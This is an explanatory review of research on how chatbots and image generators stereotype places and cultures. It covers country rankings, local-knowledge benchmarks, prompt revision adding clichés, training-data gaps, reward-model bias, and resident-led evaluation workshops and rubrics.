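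Trope bias is the repetition of clichés too mild for safety training to remove. Costa Rica ranked first for "better vibes", and the researchers think this is almost certainly because travel writers and social media users so often repeat its slogan *pura vida* ("pure life"). Proxy bias is the use of things people count to judge a quality that can't be counted. The United States and Israel ranked high for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because the press covers their start-ups and venture capital so thoroughly. Counts of start-ups and venture capital omit businesses such as a Lagos market trader's.

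These explanations are plausible, but Kerche and colleagues don't test them against one another. They had no access to the training data, and they left comparisons between their rankings and other statistics for later work. To establish proxy bias, for example, they would have to show that the ranking for entrepreneurial spirit follows venture capital more closely than it follows national income or the amount of English text about each country. The categories also overlap. The researchers use beautiful Persian poetry and "vibey" Nigerian music as examples of trope bias, then use Iranian poetry and Nigerian music to illustrate averaging bias. They acknowledge that the five categories have no hard boundaries and that the typology is their own interpretation. It is more useful as a list of things to check than as a diagnosis, and it can't show whether such biases can be corrected, which Kerche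 and colleagues doubt.

The way to change a default would depend on its cause. More text about African bread might help if the model hasn't seen enough, but it would help little if the model has seen plenty and all of it repeats the same cliché.

The University of Oxford's research announcement, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), describes a systematic preference for wealthier, Western regions. Many of the maps fit that description, but Iran, Costa Rica, Brazil and Nigeria each did well on at least one measure. The researchers did not calculate how closely the rankings follow income.

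### What a forced choice leaves out

All the questions were in English, so the results don't show which country GPT-4o-mini would choose in Portuguese or Yoruba. The study covers places within only three countries, Brazil, Britain and the United States. The researchers chose the small model after finding that its answers differed from the larger GPT-4o's only 3% of the time, but they checked this with a single question, about which places were more LGBTQ+ friendly. The two models may not agree as closely on other questions, such as those about bread or intelligence.

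The instruction to pick one also ruled out saying that the question has no sensible answer, as many people would. The model still sometimes returned "Neither" or an apology, and when asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi, it once returned "Japan". About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions about people, such as who was uglier or lazier, and least common for questions about whole societies, such as safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the model avoid personal insults but not judgements of countries. Because they counted ties and refusals together, it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from refusals.

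OpenAI raised a similar objection in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), where a spokesperson said that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. Both points are fair, since GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old and few users forbid a chatbot to explain its answers. When the researchers asked ChatGPT on its ordinary website for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer that listed countries under each of several criteria.

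Every country the model listed was rich, though, and most were Western. That is only one conversation, but it shows how a model can hedge its answer and still draw its examples from the same places. Forced choices make it easy to test thousands of pairs and find where a model leans, but open questions are then needed to find out whether users ever encounter that leaning. The rankings also get repeated without their context. Axios told its Chicago readers that ChatGPT "thinks" only 12 cities are smellier than theirs, although the model had never volunteered that opinion.

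### Knowing a place as a resident or as a visitor

A model may describe a place poorly because it lacks knowledge or because of what it selects from what it knows. Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested knowledge in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, using more than 12,000 questions and answers drawn from census data, local news and social media. The results depended heavily on which source the questions came from.

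| Source of the questions | How the models did |
|---|---|
| Census data | Poor at reasoning with numbers, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy |
| Local news | Worse than on social media, with rural areas behind cities |
| Social media | Better than on news, but dense cities caused more trouble |

The two results for cities point in opposite directions. Gao and Thebault-Spieker think that rural places have too little data, while big cities produce plenty, but in slang and complicated conversations that the models handle badly. A single score for "urban" knowledge would have averaged the two effects and might have shown no effect. The models were also better at concrete, physical questions than at questions about relationships within a community or local ways of thinking.

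*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Some answers came from official statistics, such as a county's median household income. For the rest, a language model wrote questions from local news articles and discussions on the web forum Reddit, and a second model filtered out the bad ones. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly, and none reached 15.5% on the numerical ones. Web search raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini by 13.6% but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT models by 11.4%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

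Low scores on census questions don't show that a chatbot knows a place as visitors do. Hardly anyone who has lived in a county for 40 years could state its median income, let alone the share of its cropland that farmers fertilise, and *LocalBench* includes both indicators. To find out whether a chatbot's knowledge is more like a resident's or a visitor's, researchers would have to give both groups the same questions and compare their patterns of mistakes with the chatbot's. The news articles in *LocalBench* date from 2020 and 2021 and the Reddit discussions from 2024 and 2025, so in a test built this way, a difference between scores on news and social media questions may partly reflect how recent the events are.

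People judged chatbots directly in Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker's *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025). Over 932 rounds, 230 participants chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a local and whether it was human. They usually judged the language models to be nonlocal, citing vague descriptions of space, shallow emotion and a lack of personal memories. When asked what makes someone local, locals stressed relationships and community participation, while nonlocals paid more attention to physical and temporal markers such as birthplace and length of residence. The locals' criteria are close to the kind of knowledge on which chatbots did worst in the 2026 test.

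The guesses probably understate how much local detail the models can produce, because the participants were also trying to identify machines. Someone who decides that a partner is a computer has little reason to call it a local, however well it describes the side streets. A model can also answer questions about a town's side streets correctly and still open every description with the cathedral. Tests therefore need both questions with right answers, which measure what a model can produce when asked, and free description, which measures what it produces when the user leaves the choice open.

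## Finding which part of the system adds the stereotype

Suppose somebody asks in Arabic for "a person doing sports in Egypt" and gets a jogger with pyramids in the background. The pyramids might be there because most of the training pictures captioned "Egypt" showed them, because people who rated pictures during tuning liked them, or because the request was worded in Arabic. The picture would look the same in each case. Urman and colleagues sent this request to DALL-E 3 and kept the revised prompt, which has the runner passing along the Nile while "the historic pyramids loom". An auditor who saw only the picture might have blamed the image model, although the pyramids were already in the prompt it received.

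To find which part of a system adds the stereotype, researchers have to read what passes between the parts, or change one part and leave the others alone, and Urman and colleagues did both.

### What prompt revision adds

Their 280 everyday requests cover 14 topics, including housing, holidays, policing and advertising. Each request has 32 versions. One is in English and names no place, and the other 31 each pair a language with a place, across 15 languages. This gives 8,960 requests per system. The researchers collected revised prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and from Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in March and April 2026.

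They first measured how much naming a place changes the revised prompt. For each request, they calculated the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the revised prompt with no place named and the revised prompt with the place added. A place's markedness score is the average of these distances over all its requests. The United States had the lowest score on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with requests in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, followed closely by Middle Eastern and North African places.

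A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Cairo ought to differ from one in Ohio. Most places in the ranking also differ from the English baseline in both language and location, so their scores combine the two effects. Language can't explain all of the ranking, because Germany, with requests in German, came third from the bottom, below Australia and India with requests in English. The baseline isn't neutral either. When no place was named, DALL-E 3's revision of "a family" described an East Asian mother, a white father and three children from three other ethnic groups. Some of the American score may also be ordinary variation between revisions, since a language model rarely writes the same text twice.

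The second measure, the flattening score, is the mean of term prevalence and term spread, which both describe the words that revision inserts. Urman and colleagues removed place names and then looked for distinctive words, which the system adds often for one place and rarely for others. Term prevalence is the share of a place's inserted vocabulary with distinctiveness scores in the top quarter for that system. Term spread is the share of requests in which at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words appears.

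Suppose a system inserts 1,000 different words for a country and 180 of them are distinctive, so prevalence is 0.18. If at least one of the top ten words appears in 258 of the 280 revised prompts, spread is 0.92, and the flattening score is (0.18 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.55. GPT-Image also scored 0.55 for Finland with requests in Swedish. Swiss and Nordic places scored highest overall, and all three Swiss pairings (German, French and Italian) scored above 0.48 on every system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

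| Place | Some of the words that revision inserted |
|---|---|
| Finland | snow, pine, birch, northern |
| Switzerland | alps, chalet, chocolate, fondue |
| Egypt | pyramid, sphinx, pharaonic, hieroglyph |
| Mexico | sombrero, mariachi, cactus, tacos |
| Cameroon | tropical, palm, plantain, rainforest |
| United States | suburban, skyscraper, baseball, picket |

The words added in revision often have little to do with the request. GPT-Image's revision of "a lawyer in Finland" put the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings, and DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala to "an opposition politician in Australia".

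Averaging prevalence and spread is questionable. Urman and colleagues wanted the score to be high only when both are high, but an ordinary mean doesn't require that. For the Swiss and Nordic places, only 15–22% of the inserted vocabulary was distinctive, while the top ten words appeared in 77–96% of the prompts. A geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, would lower the example above from 0.55 to 0.41 but leave a place with 0.5 and 0.6 at 0.55. The ranking therefore depends partly on the formula. Spread is the more convincing measure of flattening, because flattening means that a handful of words turn up in nearly every prompt. High prevalence could just as well reflect a rich local vocabulary. For China, the systems inserted more distinctive words, but mostly where they suited the request.

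On either reading, flattening isn't confined to poor or non-Western countries. Switzerland and Finland are among the richest countries, while Romania, poorer than both, scored near the bottom. Urman and colleagues emphasise non-Western places in their summary, which fits their markedness scores better than their flattening scores. A strong tourist image may matter more than income, since the words for Switzerland could appear in a ski brochure. The score doesn't measure how much harm the words do. The words for Switzerland suggest a holiday, those for Egypt associate a modern country with antiquity, and Imagen's list for Cameroon includes "mud".

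### Testing whether the words change the picture

Snow in a revised prompt doesn't prove that the revision caused the snow in the picture, because the image model might have drawn it anyway. The same problem applies to the word "traditional" in Alsudais's test. Across the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the words most distinctive of a place's pictures were also distinctive of its revised prompts, but this correlation doesn't show that the revisions caused the overlap.

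To test whether revising the request causes flattening, Urman and colleagues used two openly published image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev. Each model generated images for around 270 requests per country, once from the original wording and once from GPT-Image's revision, with all other settings unchanged. A vision model then described each image, and the researchers calculated flattening from the descriptions.

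| Country | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised | FLUX, original | FLUX, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 with FLUX. These figures seem to be the sum of prevalence and spread rather than their mean, since one score reaches 1.29 and the mean of two shares can't exceed 1. They can therefore be compared with one another but not with the 0.55 for Finland. The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the rise with SDXL and four-fifths with FLUX, while the American score hardly changed.

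Individual words are better evidence than the averages. The word "union", as in Union Jack, appeared in descriptions of 11.7% of FLUX's British pictures when it was given the original requests, and 40.1% when it was given the revised ones. "Rain" went from none to 8.8%, and in the Australian pictures "desert" went from none to 14.3%. The image model's habits can't explain these changes, because the same model drew both sets. Longer prompts probably make any picture more specific, but that wouldn't explain why the Australian pictures gained deserts in particular.

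India was a partial exception. The image models produced bindis (forehead marks), dhotis and curry from the original requests alone, and revision added marigolds, rangoli (patterns drawn on the floor) and the Taj Mahal. With SDXL, revision also cut "unpaved" from 6.7% of the descriptions to none, and "barefoot" was distinctive only of the pictures from original requests. Revision seems to have replaced some signs of poverty with signs of festivals, so switching it off would give users a different stereotype of India.

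The test covers only four places, uses only English requests, and includes only one revision model, the small GPT-5.4 nano. Urman and colleagues had also planned to audit xAI's system, but the company stopped returning revised prompts before they began, so all three systems come from OpenAI and Google. Cameroon is the only country south of the Sahara in the wider audit, and the causal test includes no African country, so neither provides direct evidence about a street in Lagos.

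Urman and colleagues ran a check on Switzerland to separate the effect of revision from that of language. They compared pictures from requests translated into German, French or Italian, from English requests with "in Switzerland" added, and from GPT-Image's revisions of those English requests. Revision brought in words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue". The words that separated the translated requests from the English ones, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", had no obvious link to Switzerland.

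Researchers can also remove the standing instructions that some systems add to a request and see what changes. *Aligned but Stereotypical* reports that removing them substantially reduced the number of demographic terms in the text. The experiment covered gender and other traits of people, so it doesn't show whether such instructions also add stereotypes about places, such as chalets.

### When the request is in another language

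The Swiss result might suggest that language matters little, but older image models responded to it strongly. In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher asked seven models for people of 171 national and cultural identities in 14 languages. If someone asks in Finnish for "a German person", the picture may resemble the models' other pictures of Germans or their other pictures from Finnish requests. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each group and calculated

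$$\cos(\text{identity average},e)-\cos(\text{language average},e),$$

where *e* is the embedding of the new picture. A negative score means that the picture follows the language more than the meaning.

Six of the seven models had negative average scores, but these were small, the lowest being −0.048. All but one showed a "strong" pull towards the language in at least two languages. However, "strong" means only that a score was in the lowest quarter across all combinations of model and language, so about a quarter of the combinations would qualify however weak the effect was. The content of the pictures is more persuasive. One Stable Diffusion model drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish requests, although the requests asked for people from all over the world. A smaller test with houses gave similar scores to the test with people (a correlation of 0.876).

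The experiment also shows that the pull arises in the text encoder, the part of the system that turns a request into numbers, before any drawing begins. The encoder processes the words in a series of layers. The researchers took the half-processed text from every fourth layer of two models' encoders and had the image model draw from it. The pull towards the language was mostly slight in the early layers and grew in the later ones. The encoders may have seen too little Finnish or Amharic to work out the meaning.

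All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. In many newer systems, the image model may never receive the prompt in the user's language. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, so writing in Finnish could affect the picture only through the revision step. GPT-Image-1.5 left about half of its revised prompts in languages other than English.

In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that the language of the request had little effect in six recent systems, including GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. They requested 960 everyday scenes, such as a family setting the rules for their home, and scored the social values in the pictures from −1 to 1. Switching from English to Chinese changed no value by more than 0.09 on average. Setting the scene in China instead of the United States changed "power distance", the acceptance of unequal authority, by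 0.31 with English requests and 0.28 with Chinese ones. In one pair of pictures, a guest chats face to face with the host in the scene set in the United States, but bows slightly and offers a gift with both hands in the scene set in China.

The two studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. A request in Finnish could add snow outside the window without changing how the family sits at the table. Lyu and colleagues also tested only English, Chinese, Hindi and Thai, and they used Hindi and Thai only with the three commercial systems because the open models followed those languages poorly. They cite a third possibility from a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, in which the output for requests in other languages drifted towards culturally neutral or English-dominant content. An auditor should test both for pictures that ignore the culture of the user's language and for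 pictures that caricature it, because the two problems need different remedies.

### Training pictures and captions

India's bindis appeared without any revision, so the image model must have learned them from its training data or in tuning. Training data can be narrow even when there is plenty of it. Basu and colleagues found that Norway appeared more often than Mexico in a large public collection of captioned pictures, but Norway's pictures were mostly of mountains, scenic views and bridges, while Mexico's covered more themes, including police and migrants. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that captions in that collection mentioned China more than any other country, but only 23% of the pictures with "China" in the caption showed a person.

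If Finland's pictures are like Norway's, the snow and pine may come from the data. Mexico is harder to explain this way, because its pictures were comparatively varied and revision still reduced the country to sombreros and mariachi bands. The language model that does the revising learned mostly from text, so varied pictures may not prevent it from writing a clichéd description.

Basu and colleagues also compared a generator with its own training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early model trained only on the public collection, and made 250 pictures for each noun-country pair. The real pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Most generated pictures looked like plausible members of the real set, but together they covered almost none of the real set's range. For example, the generator drew Indian cars as old and dilapidated, while the real pictures showed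 many kinds of car. This suggests that the model reduced the variety in its training data as well as reproducing the gaps in it.

Some of that difference comes from framing rather than stereotyping, because the generated pictures were often close-ups, while web photographs show things in many settings. The model is also several generations old. Repeating the comparison for DALL-E or Imagen would require training data that OpenAI and Google keep private.

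### Ratings

Human ratings can affect a generator's pictures at two points, when developers filter the training data and when they tune the finished model. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines a filter used to select training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. The filter predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. About 60% of the filter's own training pictures, and their ratings, came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the rest came from 294 AI enthusiasts, and the smallest set came from 18 volunteers.

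When the researchers ran the filter on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. None came from the museum's Islamic department or from its department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. But 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score. Only one of the 37,709 pictures from European sculpture and decorative arts reached the cut-off. The filter evidently gives photographs of objects low scores, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result reflects a bias towards Western art. For pictures of places, its bias towards landscapes and cityscapes may matter more. It would probably keep a picture of the Alps and drop one of a Swiss car park, though Taylor and colleagues didn't test this.

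The best evidence on the tuning stage concerns people rather than places. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which predict people's preferences and guide the tuning. They left the image model unchanged and adjusted only the random noise it starts from to raise the predicted preference score. The requests, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", did not mention race. With two widely used reward models, more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people were changed to show people a classifier labelled White. Tuning changes the image model itself, so its effects could be smaller or larger, but the score would push in the same direction.

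It is less clear that the stereotype comes from the raters. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) supports that view for beauty. Four scorers trained on people's preferences scored attractive faces higher. Since many such scorers started from CLIP, the researchers suggest that only the preference training produces the pattern. But Abdel Magid and colleagues found that CLIP, which did not learn from ratings, also turned more than a quarter of the pictures of women into pictures of men. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) also raises the possibility that a scorer prefers whichever picture is better made, which would look like a bias against any group the generator draws badly.

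General-purpose scorers also miss cultural details. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) tested scorers on pairs of pictures in which people had clearly judged one to be culturally better. The language model GPT-4o picked the better picture 72.5% of the time, and the paper's own scorer, trained on such judgements, picked it 83.5% of the time. A developer who used GPT-4o to tune an image model would reward the wrong picture in more than a quarter of such pairs.

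None of these studies measured what tuning does to pictures of places. A developer could find out by sending the same requests, such as "a street in Lagos", to an image model before and after tuning, with revision switched off both times. Outside researchers can run that test only when a company publishes both versions of the model.

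## Asking residents to judge the pictures

A picture generated for a workshop participant in India showed people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. The participant, a woman from Punjab, objected that nobody goes boating at a gurdwara. A tally of the picture's contents could miss this error, because shrines, water and boats all exist in Punjab. Another picture showed women wearing jewellery at a press club in Pakistan. A Pakistani viewer had never seen that, and said that women go to the press club to protest, while these women looked as if they had come for a picnic.

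Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected these comments for *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They sorted what people looked for into five kinds.

| Kind | What the viewer asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Is the named thing drawn correctly? | The Lotus Tower in Colombo, which generators could not draw |
| Missingness | What would anyone here expect to see? | No beaches, post offices or railway stations in pictures of Sri Lanka |
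| Specificity | Does it belong to us or to somebody else? | Long dresses and hijabs that looked more Arab than Pakistani |
| Coherence | Do these things, people and actions go together? | Tamil clothes and Chinese-looking lanterns at the Sinhalese new year |
| Connotation | What does the picture suggest about us? | Beards on all the men in pictures of Pakistan |

The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the example of a wink. A thin description of a wink is only that an eye closed, while a thick one includes what the wink meant. Most tests of generators are thin. They work for the Lotus Tower, which anyone can check against a photograph, but work poorly for the lower rows of the table. As with sombreros, a person has to notice that the beards matter before a computer can count them. Viewers also can't always explain their objections. Some participants could say only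 that a picture had a certain "vibe", which is hard to put on a checklist.

### Recruiting the judges and choosing the requests

Researchers first have to decide who will take part. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) received 219 replies to their call for participants in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, an earlier study of Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. They turned away people who knew a country only as tourists and people who worked for major technology firms, but accepted people who had moved abroad. Of the 52 they invited, 36 took part. For the 2025 workshops, local research partners helped choose 37 people who differed in ways that matter in each country. Muslims, for example, are a minority in Sri Lanka but not in Pakistan.

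The next decision is who writes the requests. In the 2025 workshops the participants wrote them, usually by combining an identity with a place or event, as in "a group of Punjabi women in front of Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore". People who write their own requests are experts on what the pictures should show. But requests this specific leave much less to the generator than "a street in Lahore" would, so they are a weaker test of defaults. In 2023 the researchers reworded participants' suggestions to avoid misunderstandings. "A day in Lahore" might have produced pictures of daylight, so they changed it to "People spending their day in Lahore".

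Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) used fixed templates instead, such as "Generate an image of a person in [your country]". Their study, *Back to the Communities*, involved 59 people from 19 countries. They had planned to build a benchmark, a standard test that would give each generator a score, but dropped the idea after specialists in their workshops warned against a universal test of culture. They developed a six-step procedure in its place:

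1. Each evaluator writes a short statement of who they are, including their age and their connection to the culture.
2. The group agrees on the exact wording of the requests.
3. Before seeing any pictures, each evaluator writes down what they should and should not contain.
4. The group generates at least three pictures for each request.
5. Each evaluator scores every picture in a spreadsheet and gives reasons.
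6. The group meets to compare views.

The third step is worth copying even in a much simpler test. A polished picture can make its contents seem natural, and an evaluator who has already written "office workers, buses, concrete flats" is more likely to notice that none of them appeared. Fixed templates are better for testing defaults because they allow comparisons between countries. A few requests written by residents can then uncover faults that the template designers didn't think of.

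In all three studies, people looked at pictures on their own before discussing them as a group. Once somebody remarks that every man has a beard, nobody else can give an independent opinion about beards. But people can also learn things from the discussion that they need to judge a picture. In the Pakistani workshop, two people from the mountainous north described how they celebrate Nauroz, the spring new year, one with egg-breaking contests and the other with music and sports. A woman from Punjab, who had never heard of anyone celebrating it in Lahore or Karachi, might have marked a correct picture as wrong if she had judged it alone.

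Qadri and colleagues report that such conversations changed some judgements, but they don't count how many. Asking residents to score the pictures again after the discussion would provide that number. Researchers should also keep each person's scores and reasons alongside their age, sex, region and current home, because an average doesn't show who objected or why.

### The outsider's gaze

The 2023 study used early versions of DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and two Google systems, Imagen and Parti, so its results don't show how current generators perform. The researchers made pictures for 120 requests and showed each participant the pictures for four or five of those requests, with four pictures per request. That is enough to discuss with participants but not to estimate how often a fault occurs, and Qadri and colleagues don't present the study as a systematic test of the generators.

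One of the three kinds of failure participants named was failing to draw the subject at all. Asked for Heer Ranjha, a tragic love story set in rural Punjab, a generator drew a man who looked like a north Indian king, but not Heer, the heroine. Participants found this more galling because the same generators could imitate Monet and Picasso.

The generators also defaulted to dominant cultures. "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and participants described a similar default to Indian culture within South Asia. Pictures of "a South Asian family" looked Indian to Pakistanis and Bangladeshis. Pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates people who died defending the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. Participants in the Indian groups raised this problem much less forcefully, presumably because the default was closer to their own surroundings, so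 an auditor who recruited only in India could easily have missed it.

The last failure was cliché, as when the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets with a few rickshaws. One Pakistani participant would have preferred the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, while another complained that pictures of Pakistani cities left out modern, upmarket shops. Both objected to the same kind of picture but wanted different replacements. A travel brochure might show the frescoes too, so a resident's correction can also favour the distinctive over the typical.

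Qadri and colleagues call the common thread an "outsider's gaze". One Indian participant compared the pictures to tourists' photographs. An outsider can also come from the same country. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy) pointed out that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no songs, dances or celebrations. Asked for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the festival of lights, the generator drew an upper-caste celebration. Other participants did not identify these faults. The participants could recognise a familiar way of looking, but they couldn't see the training data, so their explanation of its source is a guess.

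### The same picture, judged good and bad

Participants in the 2025 workshop in Pakistan disagreed about pictures of women in traditional clothes. Some thought the pictures made Pakistan look backward, while others thought they represented many real women and should stay. One woman argued that a picture should represent the culture and not a small minority of women. A man replied that all four pictures showed the same culture, and that one could have shown a woman from "a modern society".

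She was judging whether a particular picture was acceptable, and he was judging whether the set was. Both could be right, since four pictures can each be fair and still make an unfair set. A form with only a score per picture would record their disagreement but not the reason for it. Evaluators should therefore score single pictures and also a page of, say, 20 pictures made from the same request.

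The woman also distinguished what she wore from what she considered typical of a setting. She wore crop tops, but said she would expect women in a bazaar to wear traditional clothes. A participant from Kashmir made a similar point about variety. Adding women in hijabs might make a set of pictures more diverse elsewhere, but most Kashmiris are Muslim, so in pictures of Kashmir she also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women of other religions.

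Pakistani participants also discussed whether images should make their country look better than it is. One asked the group whether they wanted AI to "wash away our sins" and remove the electricity poles from their streets. Another answered that ambassadors would want the best possible images of the country, "but we want to have stray cats" and poles. More photographs of Lahore would not settle this argument, because it is about what the picture is for, and the participants already agree about what the streets look like.

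Kiden and colleagues recorded a similar split over a generated picture of children using technology in a Congolese village. A participant from South Africa thought it reflected everyday conditions in rural Africa. One from Britain compared it with a picture generated from a request that named no place, in which the children seemed to be in a museum. She noticed that the children in the village looked more regimented, and thought the contrast sent a message. Neither participant was listed as coming from Congo.

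### What the scores mean

Kiden and colleagues used Google's Gemini to make three pictures for each of 13 requests in each of eight countries, 312 in all. The requests included people, breakfasts, schools, landmarks, birthday parties and greetings. Of the 59 people involved, 34 took part only in the workshops that shaped the method. Members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators scored the pictures, so each country had at most three or four judges.

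The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and judged about half of those demeaning. Scores for realism and coherence were middling. The differences between countries were large. Ugandans called 60% of their pictures demeaning, partly because the pictures showed only rural and poor settings even when the request named Kampala, the capital. The Swiss found stereotypes in all of their pictures but called none demeaning. They said the pictures matched an idealised Switzerland that the country itself promotes, partly to attract tourists.

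A low score for demeaning content therefore doesn't mean that the pictures are accurate, and neither does a cheerful reaction. Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional scores to pictures of families, though many of the pictures contained alcohol. The group had laughed at pictures of people gazing adoringly at pints of Guinness, but in discussion they described the pictures as a build-up of small insults, an objection that the scores didn't reflect.

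To measure agreement within each group, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Averaged over seven questions, it was 0.53 for the Pakistani group, 0.01 for the South Korean group and −0.06 for the Nigerian group.

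The Swiss average of 0.29 is misleading because it includes two perfect scores of 1, for the questions on stereotypes and demeaning content. The Swiss gave the same answer to these questions for every picture. With no variation, *D*ₑ is zero and alpha is undefined, so the 1s are presumably a convention of the software. The other five questions average 0.01.

High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign. The Pakistani and Irish groups agreed most, and the members of each were all women in the same age range. In the South Korean group, the youngest member objected to a portrait that she thought reinforced a beauty standard of "double eyelids", but two evaluators aged 57 saw nothing demeaning in it. Recruiting only people in their twenties would have raised alpha and hidden this difference between generations.

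Gemini produced unusually similar pictures when the researchers made similar requests within a short time, even for different users. They suspect that the system was reusing stored work from recent requests. If so, three pictures made close together may contain less information than three independent ones, and spreading requests over several days would be safer.

The earlier workshops also touched on what a generator should show when a request names no place. Requests for a "standard breakfast" nearly always produced North American-style bacon and eggs, and most participants thought this was a problem. Some accepted that a generator needs a default when a request is ambiguous, but they insisted that it should not always be Western. Very different designs could meet this modest demand, from showing several breakfasts to asking where the user lives. The participants were an unusual group, since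 29 of the 34 described themselves as experts in a relevant field.

### Turning a discussion into a checklist

Workshops are too slow to repeat for every new generator. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the workshops once and use a computer to apply the results. They ran hour-long online workshops with ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both states in southern India. Each group discussed generated pictures and real photographs of two objects from its own culture.

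The researchers turned the comments into a short rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object. For example, a guide cane for a blind person must have white sections and a tip, and must not look like a wooden walking stick, which sighted people use. A picture passes only if it meets every criterion. Participants had explained these requirements by describing how people use the objects. A picture of a mridangam, a south Indian drum, must show the straps along it because players use them to tune the drum. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics without participants' help, it required a braille notetaker to have a screen, which is of no use to a blind person.

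Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures. The finished rubrics matched the majority's judgment on more than 80% of them, but this was an easy test because the researchers wrote the rubrics from the same discussions.

They then generated 50 new pictures of each object. The researcher who had led the relevant workshops applied the rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied it automatically. The two agreed on 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. But so few pictures passed that a judge could agree with the researcher on most of them by rejecting every picture. The third column of the table gives the agreement that such a judge would reach. The last column gives the agreement between the researcher and a colleague who hadn't worked with the participants.

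| Object | GPT-4o | Rejecting everything | A colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| Braille notetaker | 82% | 92% | 88% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 78% | 82% | 92% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 84% | 90% | 94% |
| Kasavu saree (white and gold garment) | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture. None of the 50 racing boat pictures met the rubric, yet GPT-4o approved 17% of them. Only about a quarter of the braille notetaker pictures it approved had passed the human check. A developer who used it to filter pictures would let through mostly bad ones.

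GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether the braille dots formed valid characters. It was worst at judging shapes, arrangements and materials, which were often what participants cared about most. Newer models would probably do better, and Johnson and colleagues, who wanted to find out whether the approach was feasible, didn't try to tune GPT-4o.

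The colleague's agreement on guide canes was low for a different reason. Whoever led the workshops remembered what participants meant by words such as "decorative" or "heavy embellishment", but the written rubric didn't make those meanings clear. Adding example pictures for borderline cases might help both people and computers.

A rubric also works better for a drum than for a street. Nearly every mridangam has the same essential parts, but no particular feature is essential to a street in Lagos. A rubric could rule out a few impossible details, such as road signs in the wrong language, but it couldn't show that a set of street pictures was typical.

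*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) avoids written criteria. The researchers worked with two disability organisations in Kenya and one in the United States, each of which had already assembled 400 photographs showing how its members wished to be seen. A designated leader then rated about 300 generated pictures from 1 to 5, and a model learned to predict those ratings. Its predictions matched the leader's ratings on other pictures significantly better than standard measures such as CLIPScore did. But one person gave all the ratings for each community, so the test shows that a model can imitate the leader without showing that the members would agree. The researchers reply that the leaders had earned the authority to speak for their communities by consulting them at length beforehand.

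### Who is a competent judge

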